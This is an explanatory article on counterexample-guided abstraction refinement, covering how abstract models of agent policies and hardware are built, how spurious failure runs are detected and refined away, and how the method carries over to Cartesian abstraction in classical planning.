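# Finding failures of agent policies by counterexample-guided abstraction refinement

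## What is a policy failure, and why look for it in a simplified model?

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) is a method for checking whether a system with too many states to examine one at a time can fail. A program searches a simplified model of the system for a failure, then checks whether the full system could fail in the same way. If it could not, the program adds detail to the simplified model and searches again. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues presented this loop in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* in 2000 as a way to verify hardware designs and programs. Researchers have since used it to compute plans and to test whether the policy that steers an agent, such as a robot, can fail.

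CEGAR grew out of model checking, in which software explores every state a mathematical model of a system can reach and checks the result against a precise requirement. This is a stronger check than testing, which covers only the cases somebody tries. It also takes much more computation, because the number of states grows very quickly with the size of the system.

### States, actions and policies

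A state is a full description of a situation at one moment. For a robot in a building it might give the robot's position, the position of every obstacle and whatever the robot remembers. A transition system adds the ways of getting from one state to the next. Saribatur and Eiter (2018), in *Towards Abstraction in ASP with an Application on Reasoning about Agent Policies*, build theirs from four parts (ASP is answer set programming, a logic-based programming language):

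- a finite set S of states
- a set S₀ of initial states, all of them members of S
- a finite set A of actions
- a transition relation Φ, which gives for each state s and action a the set Φ(s, a) of states that may come next

Φ(s, a) can contain several states because an action may have more than one possible outcome. It is empty when a is impossible in s. The concrete model is the transition system that includes every state and every transition.

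A policy is a rule or function that picks an agent's next action based on the current state or the agent's observations. It may be a few hand-written rules, a decision tree or a neural network. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) treats a policy as a mapping from states to actions. Saribatur and Eiter use a looser definition, in which a policy gives a set of acceptable plans for each state and the agent may carry out any of them. A plan is a sequence of one or more actions.

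A run under the policy is a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … that begins in an initial state. Each later state is a possible result of taking the action the policy chose in the previous state. One policy can have a great many runs, because there may be many initial states, ties between actions and uncertain outcomes.

### Two ways to fail

A failure run is a run under the policy that either reaches an unsafe state or never reaches the goal. Write U for the set of unsafe states and G for the set of goal states. The policy is safe if

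*for every run s₀, s₁, s₂, … under the policy, and for every t ≥ 0, sₜ is not in U,*

and it achieves its goal if

*for every run s₀, s₁, s₂, … under the policy, there is some t ≥ 0 for which sₜ is in G.*

Both are claims about all runs, so a single run is enough to refute either. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) check decision-tree policies against both kinds of requirement on two standard control problems. In CartPole, a moving cart must balance a pole, and the policy fails if the pole falls over or the cart leaves the allowed area. In MountainCarContinuous, a car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough energy to climb out, and the policy fails if the car does not reach the hilltop within 200 steps.

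A run that enters an unsafe state demonstrates a failure as soon as it gets there. A run that never reaches the goal has no such moment, since at any step the agent might still succeed later. But because S is finite, a run with more steps than there are states must visit some state twice, and whatever took the agent from the first visit to the second can happen again. A finite stretch followed by a loop is therefore enough to describe a run that goes on forever without success. A deadline, like the 200 steps for the car, removes the difficulty, because the agent fails if it has not reached the goal by step 200.

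Many verification tools for learned policies check only whether the policy picks a forbidden action in one state or a small neighbourhood of states, such as driving forward with an obstacle directly ahead. Marzari and colleagues call this step-wise verification and regard it as the most mature part of the field. However, it does not cover what happens next, and small errors can add up over a long run even when each decision passes the check. CEGAR is used to find failures that are properties of whole runs.

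### The search for a missing person

Saribatur and Eiter illustrate the problem with a robot that looks for a missing person on an n × n grid. The robot does not know in advance which cells hold obstacles. Its policy is to move repeatedly to the farthest point it can see and reach until it sees the person, and then to go to them. The goal is a state in which the robot and the person occupy the same cell. The obstacle layout is part of the state, so each possible layout gives at least one initial state of its own, and the policy works only if it reaches the goal from every initial state.

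This policy can fail even on a 3 × 3 grid. An earlier paper, *Reactive Policies with Planning for Action Languages* (Saribatur and Eiter, 2016), gives three layouts of that size for a robot that has no memory and sees along its row and column. In all three, the robot starts in the corner cell (1,1) and first moves to (3,1), the farthest cell it can reach. In one layout, it goes on to find the person. In another, the farthest reachable cell from (3,1) is (1,1), so the robot moves back and forth between the two corners forever. In the third, two cells tie for farthest. Choosing one brings the person into view, while choosing the other may send the robot into a loop.

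The layout with the tie also counts as a failure, because the definition requires success on every run and the robot may not find the person. Saribatur and Eiter assume that the obstacles never wall the person off, since no policy could succeed on such a layout. Checking the shuttling robot's moves one at a time would miss its failure, because each move obeys the rule and harms nobody, and only the sequence is at fault.

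### Why trying every case fails

Simulating the policy on every layout is practical only for small grids. Each of the n² cells is either free or blocked, which gives 2 to the power n² layouts. For n = 3 that is 512, and a laptop can try them all. For n = 8 it is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and a computer that checked a billion layouts per second would need about 585 years. There are even more states than layouts, because each layout allows many positions for the robot and the person. When Saribatur and Eiter searched for a failure directly in the unsimplified problem, the search ran out of time or memory on larger grids, for example at n = 64. With more sophisticated policies, this happened on smaller grids.

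Hardware engineers called this growth the state explosion problem. In *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*, the 2003 journal version of their work, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues write that compact encodings of sets of states let model checkers handle some examples with more than 10²⁰ states, and later more than 10¹²⁰. They still describe state explosion as a major hurdle for large industrial designs. For comparison, a grid of only 20 × 20 cells has about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ obstacle layouts.

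Saribatur and Eiter proved that deciding whether a policy of this kind works is in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input, though possibly in exponential time. They also report lower bounds for realistic cases, so a better general algorithm probably would not make the direct approach fast for every policy.

Sampling needs little computation by comparison, but it can miss rare failures. One CartPole policy that König and colleagues examined, a decision tree of depth 10, had a nearly perfect average score. They sampled 10⁸ start states and found 12 from which the policy failed within 200 steps. At that rate, a test of 1,000 random episodes has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including a failure.

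### Merging states

Abstraction makes the model smaller by treating different states as one. Sarıbatur (2019), in *Abstraction for Reasoning about Agent Behavior with Answer Set Programming*, compares it to planning a trip, where one picks the destination before thinking about the subway to the airport. Formally, an abstraction is a map h from concrete states to abstract states, and each abstract state stands for all the concrete states that h maps to it. For the search robot, h might merge layouts that differ only in cells the robot cannot see.

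The abstract model also needs transitions, which Clarke and colleagues define by a rule called existential abstraction. Abstract state x has a transition to abstract state y whenever at least one concrete state in x has a transition to at least one concrete state in y. Likewise, an abstract state is initial if it contains at least one concrete initial state. When we analyze a policy, we count only the transitions that the policy can take.

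Their example is a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. Suppose h keeps red and merges green and yellow into one abstract state, "go". The step from red to green becomes a transition from red to go, and the step from yellow to red becomes one from go to red. The step from green to yellow begins and ends inside go, so it becomes a transition from go to itself.

The abstract model keeps every run of the concrete model. If we replace each state in a concrete run with the abstract state that contains it, every step has a matching abstract transition, because a single concrete step is enough to create one. An abstract model that keeps every concrete run in this way is called an over-approximation, and it may also contain runs that cannot happen in the concrete model. Any failure run in the concrete model has a corresponding one in the abstract model, so if a search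 of the abstract model finds no failure at all, the policy cannot fail in the concrete model either.

This guarantee depends on building the model with care. Peper, Kapadia and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems*, list four mistakes that inexperienced model-builders tend to make:

- leaving part of the concrete state space uncovered
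- leaving out transitions that can happen
- deleting odd-looking behaviour without proof that the deletion is harmless
- translating the requirement badly into the terms of the abstract model

The last of these is easy to commit with goals. Suppose an abstract state contains some concrete states where the robot has found the person and some where it has not, and the modeller labels it "found". A run that stays forever in the "not found" states then looks like a success, and the search misses a real failure. To prevent this, either the map h must keep goal states separate from the others, or the modeller must count a mixed abstract state as not yet at the goal. For unsafe states, the cautious choice is to count an abstract state as unsafe if any concrete state in it is unsafe.

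### Real failures and false ones

The abstract model keeps every concrete run, but it can also contain extra ones. For example, the abstract traffic light has a run red, go, go, go, … that never returns to red, although the real light always does. Each step in this run matches some concrete transition, but those transitions do not form a concrete run. The transition from go to go exists because green changes to yellow. To use it twice in a row, the light would have to be both yellow and green between the two steps.

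A failure run in the abstract model is an abstract counterexample until someone checks it against the concrete model. It is a genuine counterexample if some concrete run reproduces it, and a spurious one if none does, as with the endless "go".

Transitions from an abstract state to itself are a common source of spurious counterexamples when the requirement is to reach a goal. Peper and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that moves 2.5 units per step on a field of 50 by 40 units. They divide each coordinate and the heading into ten ranges, so an abstract state is a cell of 5 by 4 units with a 36-degree range of headings. If a step can begin and end in the same abstract state, that state gets a transition to itself, and the abstract vehicle can stay there forever. The real vehicle has to leave within three steps because of its speed and because it can turn so little while it remains in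 the same abstract state.

How often an alarm is false depends on the system and on how coarse the model is. Saribatur and Eiter readily found spurious failures when they left out most of the details of the search problem. König and colleagues found that false alarms were rare for the mountain car. Their method is not CEGAR, but it also follows sets of states that may be larger than the true ones, so it can prove that a region is safe but may be wrong when it labels one "unsafe". They divided the car's start positions into 16,384 small regions. Of the regions for which they could not prove success, 98.6% contained a concrete start from which the car missed its goal.

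One can also simplify a model by removing behaviour, which gives an under-approximation. Any failure found in it is real, but finding none does not show that the policy has no failures, because one may lie in the removed behaviour. CEGAR starts from an over-approximation and refines it when a failure turns out to be a false alarm.

### The loop

Kroening, Groce and Clarke describe the traditional form of CEGAR as four basic steps. Applied to a policy, they are:

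1. Abstract: choose which concrete states to merge, and build an over-approximation of the policy's behaviour.
2. Search: look for a failure run in the abstract model.
3. Check: try to reproduce the abstract counterexample in the concrete model.
4. Refine: if it is spurious, split abstract states or add back omitted detail so that it disappears, and return to the search.

The traffic light needs only one refinement. Splitting "go" back into green and yellow removes the endless run, and the next search finds no failure. Here the refined model is the same as the concrete one. In a larger system, most states can hopefully stay merged, because most distinctions between them don't affect whether the requirement holds.

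The loop can end in three ways. If the search finds no abstract counterexample, the policy has no failure in the concrete model. If the check reproduces an abstract counterexample in the concrete model, the policy does have a failure, and the concrete run shows the initial state and the steps that lead to the failure. Otherwise, the program keeps refining the abstraction until it runs out of time or memory, and whether the policy can fail remains unknown.

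With a finite concrete model and unlimited time, the loop would always reach one of the first two endings. Each refinement adds detail to the abstract model, until at the latest every abstract state contains a single concrete state. By then the abstract model is as large as the concrete one, and the simplification has saved nothing. With their search robot, Saribatur and Eiter easily found a candidate failure in the abstract model, and checking it was faster than searching the original problem. But in the worst case, one has to check all the spurious candidates before reaching a real one.

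## How does Clarke's loop tell a real failure from a false one?

Suppose an agent moves around a ring of eight positions, numbered 0 to 7. It starts at 0, its policy adds 2 modulo 8 at every step, and position 5 is unsafe. The agent visits 0, 2, 4 and 6 repeatedly, so it never reaches 5. If a program merges the positions into four pairs, {0,1}, {2,3}, {4,5} and {6,7}, the agent in this abstract model can go from {0,1} to {2,3} to {4,5}, which contains the unsafe position. Clarke and colleagues worked out how a program can automatically detect that this failure run is spurious and then change the pairs to eliminate it.

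### What the abstract model guarantees

Let h(s) be the abstract state that contains the concrete state s, and write s → t if the policy can take the agent from s to t in one step. In this notation, existential abstraction and the cautious labelling of unsafe states come down to three rules:

- *An abstract state x is initial if h(s) = x for some s in S₀.*
- *There is a transition x → y if h(s) = x and h(t) = y for some s and t with s → t.*
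- *An abstract state x is unsafe if h(s) = x for some s in U.*

The proof that safety carries over from the abstract model to the policy has one step for each rule. If the policy has a concrete run s₀, s₁, …, sₖ that ends in an unsafe state, then h(s₀) is initial, the abstract model has the transitions h(s₀) → h(s₁) → … → h(sₖ), and h(sₖ) is unsafe. So if the abstract model contains no failure run, the policy is safe. The same argument works for runs that never reach the goal, because goal states are labelled cautiously.

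Clarke and colleagues prove a more general result for requirements in ACTL*, a temporal logic (a formal language for claims about behaviour over time). These requirements can combine "always", "eventually", "next" and "until", but they must be claims about all runs, such as "never enter an unsafe state" or "eventually reach the goal". The result does not cover "from anywhere, the agent can get back to its charger", because this requires only that a suitable run exists, and the abstract run that seems to confirm it may be spurious.

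Their theorem also requires h to keep apart any two states that differ on a basic condition in the requirement. On the ring, that would forbid merging 4 with 5. The cautious labelling lets us merge them, but this adds a false alarm.

### The path check

Suppose the search returns the abstract counterexample x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. The program works out which concrete states a real run could occupy at each step:

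1. Take the concrete initial states that lie in x₁, and call this set Q₁.
2. Find every state the policy can reach in one step from Q₁, keep those that lie in x₂, and call the result Q₂.
3. Continue in the same way through x₃, x₄ and so on.
4. If one of the sets is empty, stop. The counterexample is spurious.
5. If Qₙ contains an unsafe state, the counterexample is genuine.

In symbols, *Q₁ = x₁ ∩ S₀ and Qᵢ = Img(Qᵢ₋₁) ∩ xᵢ*, where Img(Q) is the set of one-step successors of states in Q. If Qₙ contains no unsafe state, the counterexample is also spurious, though this can happen only when xₙ contains both safe and unsafe states.

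If a counterexample is genuine, the program can recover a concrete run by working backwards. It picks an unsafe state in Qₙ, then a state in Qₙ₋₁ that leads to it, and so on down to Q₁. Such a state always exists because each set after Q₁ contains only successors of states in the previous set. Clarke's program stores the sets as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), compact graphs that encode yes-or-no functions, so it does not have to list the states one by one.

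For the run {0,1}, {2,3}, {4,5} on the ring, the sets are {0}, {2} and {4}. The last set doesn't contain 5, so the counterexample is spurious.

### Dead ends and bad states

When the check fails, the trouble lies in the last abstract state xᵢ whose set Qᵢ is not empty. Clarke and colleagues sort the concrete states in it into three groups:

- Dead-end states are the ones in Qᵢ. A real run can reach them along the counterexample, but it cannot go on from them to xᵢ₊₁.
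- Bad states do have a transition into xᵢ₊₁, but no real run that follows the counterexample gets to them.
- Irrelevant states are all the others.

Clarke et al. give an example with twelve values in four abstract states, {1,2,3}, {4,5,6}, {7,8,9} and {10,11,12}. The search returns all four in order, and the check produces {1,2,3}, {4,5,6}, {9} and then the empty set. In {7,8,9}, the dead end is 9, and the bad state is 7, which is the only reason the abstract model has a transition to {10,11,12}. To remove the counterexample, the program must put 7 and 9 into different abstract states. The remaining state, 8, is irrelevant and can go with either.

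On the ring, {4,5} is the last abstract state of the counterexample, so there is no next one to reach. The same idea applies with "is unsafe" in place of "has a transition to the next abstract state", which makes 4 the dead end and 5 the bad state. The program splits the pair and searches again. If the search always returns a shortest counterexample, the loop goes through four rounds:

| Round | Abstract counterexample | Sets in the check | Dead end | Bad state |
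|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {0,1}, {2,3}, {4,5} | {0}, {2}, {4} | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | {0,1}, {2,3}, {5} | {0}, {2}, ∅ | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | {0,1}, {3}, {5} | {0}, ∅ | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | {0}, {2}, {4}, {6,7}, {1}, {3}, {5} | {0}, {2}, {4}, {6}, ∅ | 6 | 7 |

Each of the first two splits removes one false run, but a similar one replaces it and breaks a step earlier. After the third split, the false run has to take a longer route through {6,7} and doesn't break until it gets there. After the fourth split, every position is its own abstract state. The search then finds only the run 0, 2, 4, 6, 0, …, which proves that the policy is safe, but the program has had to rebuild the whole concrete model to prove this.

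Two abstract states, "even" and "odd", would have been enough. Adding 2 modulo 8 takes even positions to even positions, so there is no transition from "even" to "odd". The start is even and 5 is odd, so the first search would have shown that 5 is unreachable.

### The same ring with a real failure

If we change one move, so that the policy takes the agent from 6 to 7 instead of to 0, then the run 0, 2, 4, 6, 7, 1, 3, 5 is a real failure.

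The first three rounds are the same as before. In round 4 the search again returns {0}, {2}, {4}, {6,7}, {1}, {3}, {5}. The check reaches {6}, whose only successor is 7. Since 7 is not in {1}, the counterexample is spurious, and the program splits {6,7}. The next search returns 0, 2, 4, 6, 7, 1, 3, 5, with one position per abstract state, and the check succeeds.

Position 7 was a bad state in round 4, even though a real run reaches it, because the run gets there one step too late to match that counterexample. Clarke and colleagues describe bad states as unreachable, which is correct only for runs that follow the counterexample step by step.

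The genuine failure was in the abstract model from the start, because an over-approximation keeps every run. With the original pairs, it is the run {0,1}, {2,3}, {4,5}, {6,7}, {6,7}, {0,1}, {2,3}, {4,5}. The program did not find it earlier because shorter runs came first. Clarke and colleagues use a heuristic in which, before splitting anything, their program searches for a failure among all the concrete states the counterexample covers, ignoring the order in which the counterexample visits them. In round 4 the counterexample covers all eight positions, so this search would have found the failure one split sooner. The extra search makes the loop slightly slower when there is nothing to find.

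### Failures that go on forever

If the requirement is to reach a goal, a counterexample can be a finite sequence of abstract states followed by a loop. The program can write out the loop several times in a row and run the path check on the result. The number of copies it needs is less obvious, because one abstract loop can contain several concrete loops that have different lengths and begin at different points. The sets in the check eventually repeat, but their period is the least common multiple of those lengths, which can be exponentially large.

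Clarke and colleagues prove that checking a finite number of copies of the loop is enough. Let m be the number of concrete states in the smallest abstract state on the loop. They write out the loop m + 1 times and check whether a concrete run can follow the whole path. If one can, it visits the smallest abstract state at least m + 1 times, so it must be in the same concrete state on two of those visits, and it can repeat the stretch between them forever. Conversely, any real endless run that follows the loop begins by following these m + 1 copies, so it passes the check.

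The traffic light that merges green and yellow into "go" needs three copies of "go", since "go" contains two states. The path is red, go, go, go, and the sets are {red}, {green}, {yellow} and then the empty set, because yellow leads back to red. So the endless "go" is spurious. The conference paper by Clarke and colleagues specifies only m copies, here two, which is one too few. With red, go, go, the check would end at {yellow} and accept a run that cannot happen. The 2003 journal version has the correct number.

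When the abstract states are very coarse, m can be very large, which is another reason to search the counterexample's concrete states directly before unwinding the loop.

### Why the smallest split is hard to find

An abstract state containing only two concrete states can be split in only one way. In larger abstract states, there may be many ways to separate the dead-end states from the bad ones, and it seems sensible to pick the split that creates the fewest new abstract states. Clarke and colleagues call this the coarsest refinement.

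In Clarke's loop, an abstract state lists the allowed values for each group of variables separately, as in Cartesian abstraction in planning. A split therefore has to divide the values of one or more groups. In Clarke's example, the first variable can be 3, 4 or 5 and the second can be 7, 8 or 9. Dividing the first into {3,4} and {5} and the second into {7}, {8} and {9} separates the dead ends from the bad states with six abstract states. Dividing the first into {3} and {4,5} and the second into {7,9} and {8} is better because it separates them with only four.

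Finding the coarsest refinement is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm always finds it unless P = NP. In the proof, a matrix represents an abstract state with two variables, with a row for each value of one variable and a column for each value of the other. A cell contains 0 for a dead-end state, 1 for a bad state and x for an irrelevant one. Two columns can stay merged if no row has a 0 in one of them and a 1 in the other.

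Any graph can be turned into a square matrix with one row and one column for each vertex. The matrix has 1 on the diagonal, x where an edge joins two vertices, and 0 where no edge does. Two columns can merge exactly when an edge joins their vertices. Merging the columns into at most K groups is therefore the same as dividing the graph into at most K cliques, which are sets of vertices that are all joined to each other. Richard Karp proved in 1972 that this clique problem is NP-complete. Adding a few columns that prevent the rows from merging extends the proof to the full problem.

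The x cells, which stand for irrelevant states, make the problem hard. Without them, there is a single coarsest refinement, and a simple rule finds it in polynomial time. The rule lets two values of a variable stay together if swapping one for the other never turns a dead-end state into a bad one. Clarke's program uses this rule in every case by treating irrelevant states as bad. The resulting split is always correct but may not be the smallest.

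### Small splits can still lead to a large model

Even solving that problem perfectly would not guarantee a small final model, because it concerns only one split at a time. On the ring, each of the four splits was as small as possible, and the program still ended with all eight positions.

The starting pairs were part of the trouble. Each contained one even and one odd position, and the loop can split abstract states but not merge them, so even the predicate "x is even" would have cut the pairs into eight single positions.

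Clarke's program builds its first abstraction from the text of the system and the requirement. It merges two states if every condition in those texts has the same truth value in both. In one example, x and y range over 0, 1 and 2, and the conditions are x = y, x < y and y = 2. Each condition has the same truth value for (0,0) as for (1,1), so these two pairs share an abstract state. In total, the nine pairs form five abstract states. Conditions such as x < y are why the program treats variables in groups. There are 262,144 ways to map the nine pairs to four abstract values, and only 64 of them treat x and y separately.

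If the ring's policy contains no conditions, the only one available is x = 5 from the requirement. The program then starts with {5} and an abstract state for the other seven positions. For the original, safe policy, the first counterexample goes from the large abstract state straight to {5}. The dead end is 0, the bad state is 3, and the other five positions are irrelevant. What happens next depends on where they go:

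| Irrelevant positions join | Spurious counterexamples | Abstract states at the end |
|---|---|---|
| the bad state | 4 | 6 |
| the dead end | 3 | 5 |
| whichever of the two has the same parity | 1 | 3 |

Every split in the table cuts one abstract state into two, so the three options are equally coarse at each step. Clarke and colleagues use the first rule and mention the second as an alternative. The third is the best, but nothing in the counterexample suggests splitting by parity.

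On a finite model, the number of splits is limited because each split adds at least one abstract state. A model with N concrete states that starts with k abstract states needs at most N − k splits. The ring has eight concrete states and starts with four pairs, so its limit is 8 − 4 = 4, and the loop made all four splits.

### Results on hardware

Clarke and colleagues built the loop into the model checker NuSMV and compared it with NuSMV plus a standard reduction that drops variables with no influence on the requirement. The loop was faster on all seven designs they tested, three of which were industrial. The speedup was about 1.2-fold on a design called "guidance", 4-fold on a PCI bus and 41-fold on the largest industrial design. The loop also needed between 2 and 39 times fewer additional BDD nodes during the check itself. It did not always save memory overall, because building the abstract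 model sometimes took more nodes than building the original. Another small design, reported only in the 2000 paper, gained almost nothing.

The hardest test was a multimedia processor from Fujitsu, described in about 61,500 lines of code. NuSMV failed on it with the standard reduction, and so did another leading model checker. The loop simplified 144 of roughly 350 variables at the start, needed three refinements, and found a previously unknown bug.

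However, much of the simplification was done by hand before the loop started. Leaving out three units of the processor reduced it to about 4,000 registers, and Fujitsu's engineers then removed the circuits that carry data, which left about 500. The experiment is good evidence that refinement can finish a job too large for a direct check, but it does not show that the program could have simplified the full processor unaided.

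Hardware engineers still use the loop. *NeuroAbs* (2026) presents a tool that replaces statements in a circuit description with simpler ones. When a counterexample is spurious, the tool strips it down to the signals that cause the violation and restores only the original statements behind those signals, which reduces the number of rounds.

### Predicates from a proof

The dead-end and bad states show where a path breaks, but reveal little about any general reason, such as parity. Many tools now look for the reason in a proof that the path is impossible. These tools use predicates, and two concrete states share an abstract state if every predicate has the same truth value in both. With k predicates, there are at most 2^k abstract states.

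The proof yields new predicates through Craig interpolation, which Rümmer (2025), in *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification*, surveys. Cut an impossible path at some point, and let A be a formula for everything before the cut and B a formula for everything after it. A and B contradict each other. An interpolant is a formula I with three properties:

- A implies I.
- I contradicts B.
- Apart from standard arithmetic symbols, I contains only symbols that occur in both A and B.

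The two halves of a path share only the state at the cut, so I is a condition on a single state and can serve as a predicate.

For linear inequalities, the interpolant comes almost directly out of the proof. In one of Rümmer's examples, A consists of y ≥ 1 and z ≥ x + 2y + 2, while B consists of x ≥ 0 and z ≤ 2. Rewrite each inequality so that it has the form "something ≥ 0", and add them up with the first one counted twice:

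*2(y − 1) + (z − x − 2y − 2) + x + (2 − z) = −2*

The left side is a sum of terms that should all be at least 0, so the four inequalities cannot hold together. The part of the sum that comes from A simplifies to z − x − 4, which gives the interpolant z ≥ x + 4. The variable y, which does not occur in B, has cancelled out. Farkas' lemma guarantees that a combination of this kind exists whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution in the real numbers.

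A path with n states needs a sequence of interpolants I₁, …, Iₙ, one for each state. I₁ is true in every initial state. If Iᵢ is true before a step, Iᵢ₊₁ is true after it. Iₙ is false in every unsafe state. Once the program adds all of them as predicates, no abstract run with n states can lead from an initial state to an unsafe one. This removes every false alarm of that length, but those of other lengths may remain.

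On the ring, the impossible path that starts at 0, makes two moves and ends at 5 has more than one valid sequence of interpolants. One is x = 0, x = 2, x = 4. If these are the only predicates, position 6 still shares an abstract state with 5, so the loop needs another round to add x = 6 and ends with five abstract states. Another valid sequence is "x is even" at all three points. It adds only one predicate and proves the policy safe for runs of any length, because every move keeps x even. Interpolation can therefore produce the useful predicate, but whether it does depends on which proof the solver finds.

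Whether an interpolant can be found also depends on which statements formulas may include. For example, "x is even" is not an inequality. Rümmer notes that integer arithmetic is guaranteed to have interpolants without quantifiers ("for all" or "there exists") only if formulas may include statements such as "2 divides x".

In practice, the method handled much larger programs than earlier methods could. Henzinger, Jhala and colleagues (2004), in *Abstractions from proofs*, added it to the model checker Blast and applied it to C programs of more than 130,000 lines. They report that approaches that keep more detail than they need could not do this. Some current verifiers let the user choose the refinement. *Theta as a Horn Solver* (2025) describes one whose abstraction type and refinement algorithm are separate, exchangeable parts.

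Overly specific predicates are a more serious problem when the state space is infinite, because the refinement loop may then never stop. Jhala and McMillan's *A Practical and Complete Approach to Predicate Refinement* gives a short program that copies i to x and j to y, then lowers x and y by 1 until x is 0. If i and j were equal, y must also be 0 at the end. A method that works backwards from the failed requirement (by weakest preconditions) first produces predicates such as x = 0 and y = 0. The next counterexample goes through the program's loop once and adds x = 1 and y = 1, the one after that adds x = 2 and y = 2, and so on forever. Ordinary interpolation can also keep adding predicates in this way. Yet i = j, x = 0 and x = y are enough to prove the program correct.

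Their remedy is to restrict the interpolants to a small language, such as one with no number larger than k. The program raises k only when it finds a path it cannot rule out with the predicates the language allows. If some finite set of predicates can prove the requirement, this procedure will eventually find a sufficient set. In the example it succeeds with k = 0, because without the number 1 the solver must use general relations such as x = y. On the ring, a language that excluded the number 4 but allowed "x is even" would rule out the sequence x = 0, x = 2, x = 4 in the same way.

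## How does Cartesian abstraction apply the loop to planning?

Clarke and colleagues built the loop to look for runs that should not exist, whereas planning software looks for a sequence of actions that takes an agent to its goal. Seipp and Helmert adapted the loop to this search in *Counterexample-Guided Cartesian Abstraction Refinement* (2013) and gave the full algorithm with proofs in *Counterexample-Guided Cartesian Abstraction Refinement for Classical Planning* (2018).

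Finding a policy's failures becomes a planning problem if we make the unsafe states the goal and allow only the actions that the policy would choose. A plan is then a run that reaches an unsafe state, and a proof that no plan exists shows that the policy is safe.

### What a planning task contains

A classical planning task has four parts:

- a finite list of variables v₁, …, vₙ, each with a finite set of possible values, called its domain
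- a finite set of operators, which are the available actions, each with a precondition, an effect and a cost of at least 0
- one initial state, which gives every variable a value
- a goal, which gives values for some of the variables

An atom is a variable paired with a value, such as "ball = A". An operator has a precondition and an effect, each a set of atoms. It is applicable in a state if the state contains every atom in its precondition. Applying it gives the variables in the effect their new values and leaves the others unchanged, so there is only one possible outcome. A plan is optimal if no other plan has a lower cost.

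Seipp and Helmert's running example is a robot with one gripper, G, that must carry a ball from room A to room B. The variable "robot" can be A or B, and "ball" can be A, B or G. Every operator costs 1:

| Operator | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| move-A-B | robot = A | robot = B |
| move-B-A | robot = B | robot = A |
| grab-in-A | robot = A, ball = A | ball = G |
| grab-in-B | robot = B, ball = B | ball = G |
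| drop-in-A | robot = A, ball = G | ball = A |
| drop-in-B | robot = B, ball = G | ball = B |

A state such as ⟨A, G⟩ lists the robot's value first and the ball's second. The initial state is ⟨A, A⟩ and the goal is ball = B. The optimal plan is grab-in-A, move-A-B, drop-in-B, which has cost 3.

### A candidate plan in place of a suspected failure

The abstract model is again an over-approximation, but each transition is now labelled with an operator. The program searches for a path with the lowest total weight from the abstract initial state to an abstract goal state, and uses it as a candidate plan. If the check reproduces the plan in the concrete model, the program has solved the task. Otherwise, the program refines the abstract model at the point where the plan fails. If the abstract model has no path to the goal, the task has no solution.

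A plan that passes the check is always optimal, because any better concrete plan would also appear in the abstract model, and the search would have returned it instead.

The check is simpler than Clarke's, which computes a set of concrete states for each step of the path. Here there is one known initial state and each operator has one outcome, so each set contains at most one state. The program therefore just executes the plan and checks whether it works. This would be harder if the initial state were only partly specified.

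### An earlier transfer, to games

Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues (2005), in *Counterexample-guided Planning*, had already proposed using the loop for planning, in a more general setting. They consider games in which player 1 wants a reward of at least p, player 2 tries to prevent this, and some moves are random. A plan picks player 1's move in each state, so it is a policy. A counterexample is a strategy for player 2 that keeps player 1's reward below p.

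The abstraction is designed to put player 1 at a disadvantage. An abstract state where player 1 moves has a transition only if every concrete state in it has a matching one. An abstract state where player 2 moves has a transition if at least one concrete state in it has a matching one. The reward of an abstract state is the lowest reward of any concrete state in it. So if player 1 can get p in the abstract game, she can also get it in the real one.

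When player 2 wins the abstract game, the program looks for an abstract state to split. It can separate concrete states by the moves they allow or by their rewards. In one example, player 1 needs an average reward of 0.5. The first abstraction guarantees only 0.15, one split raises the guarantee to 0.25, and another to 0.6.

However, Seipp and Helmert showed that the algorithm can give a wrong answer even without an opponent or randomness. Their example has four states, I, A, B and C, with rewards 2, 1, 1 and 0. The transitions are I → A, A → A, A → C, B → C and C → B. Player 1 can go to A and stay there for an average reward of 1, so a target of 0.75 is achievable. The algorithm groups A and B because they have the same reward. The abstract state {A, B} has no transition to itself, because B cannot go to A or stay at B. The best abstract run therefore alternates between {A, B} and {C} and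 averages 0.5. Neither way of splitting separates A from B, so the algorithm wrongly reports that 0.75 is impossible.

Chatterjee and colleagues also describe a version for deterministic systems. It starts by ignoring all variables, finds an abstract plan, and uses a satisfiability solver to check whether the plan works. If the plan fails, the solver's proof shows which variables are responsible, and the program adds them to the abstraction. The paper reports no experiments with either version.

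### Cartesian sets

Adding a variable to the whole model can be wasteful if the variable matters in only a few places. Seipp and Helmert therefore chose abstract states that the program can split one at a time.

A set of states is Cartesian if it has the form

*A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ, where each Aᵢ is a subset of the domain of vᵢ.*

For example, {B} × {A, G} contains the two states in which the robot is in room B and the ball is in room A or in the gripper. The set containing just ⟨A, G⟩ and ⟨B, A⟩ is not Cartesian, because any product that contains both also contains ⟨A, A⟩ and ⟨B, G⟩. An abstraction is Cartesian if all its abstract states are Cartesian sets.

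Planning researchers use four main classes of abstraction, each of which includes the one before it:

| Class | What it can do | Example with one ball |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | keep some variables in full and ignore the others | keep only "robot", for 2 abstract states |
| Domain abstraction | group the values of each variable, in the same way everywhere | also separate ball = A from {B, G}, for 4 |
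| Cartesian abstraction | divide the states into any Cartesian sets | also split {B, G}, but only where robot = B, for 5 |
| Merge-and-shrink | divide the states in any way | put ⟨A, B⟩, ⟨A, G⟩ and ⟨B, A⟩ together |

Projections are the basis of pattern databases, tables that store the distance to the goal from each abstract state. Projections are hard to refine gradually because adding a variable with two values doubles the number of abstract states, and adding one with more values increases it by a larger factor. Ten such refinements make the model at least 1,024 times as large, while ten Cartesian refinements add only ten abstract states.

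Merge-and-shrink combines variables step by step through lookup tables, and after each step it can treat some combinations of values as equal. This makes it easy to find the abstract state for a given concrete state, but hard to work out which concrete states an abstract state contains. Testing whether an operator leads from one abstract state to another therefore takes a lot of computation.

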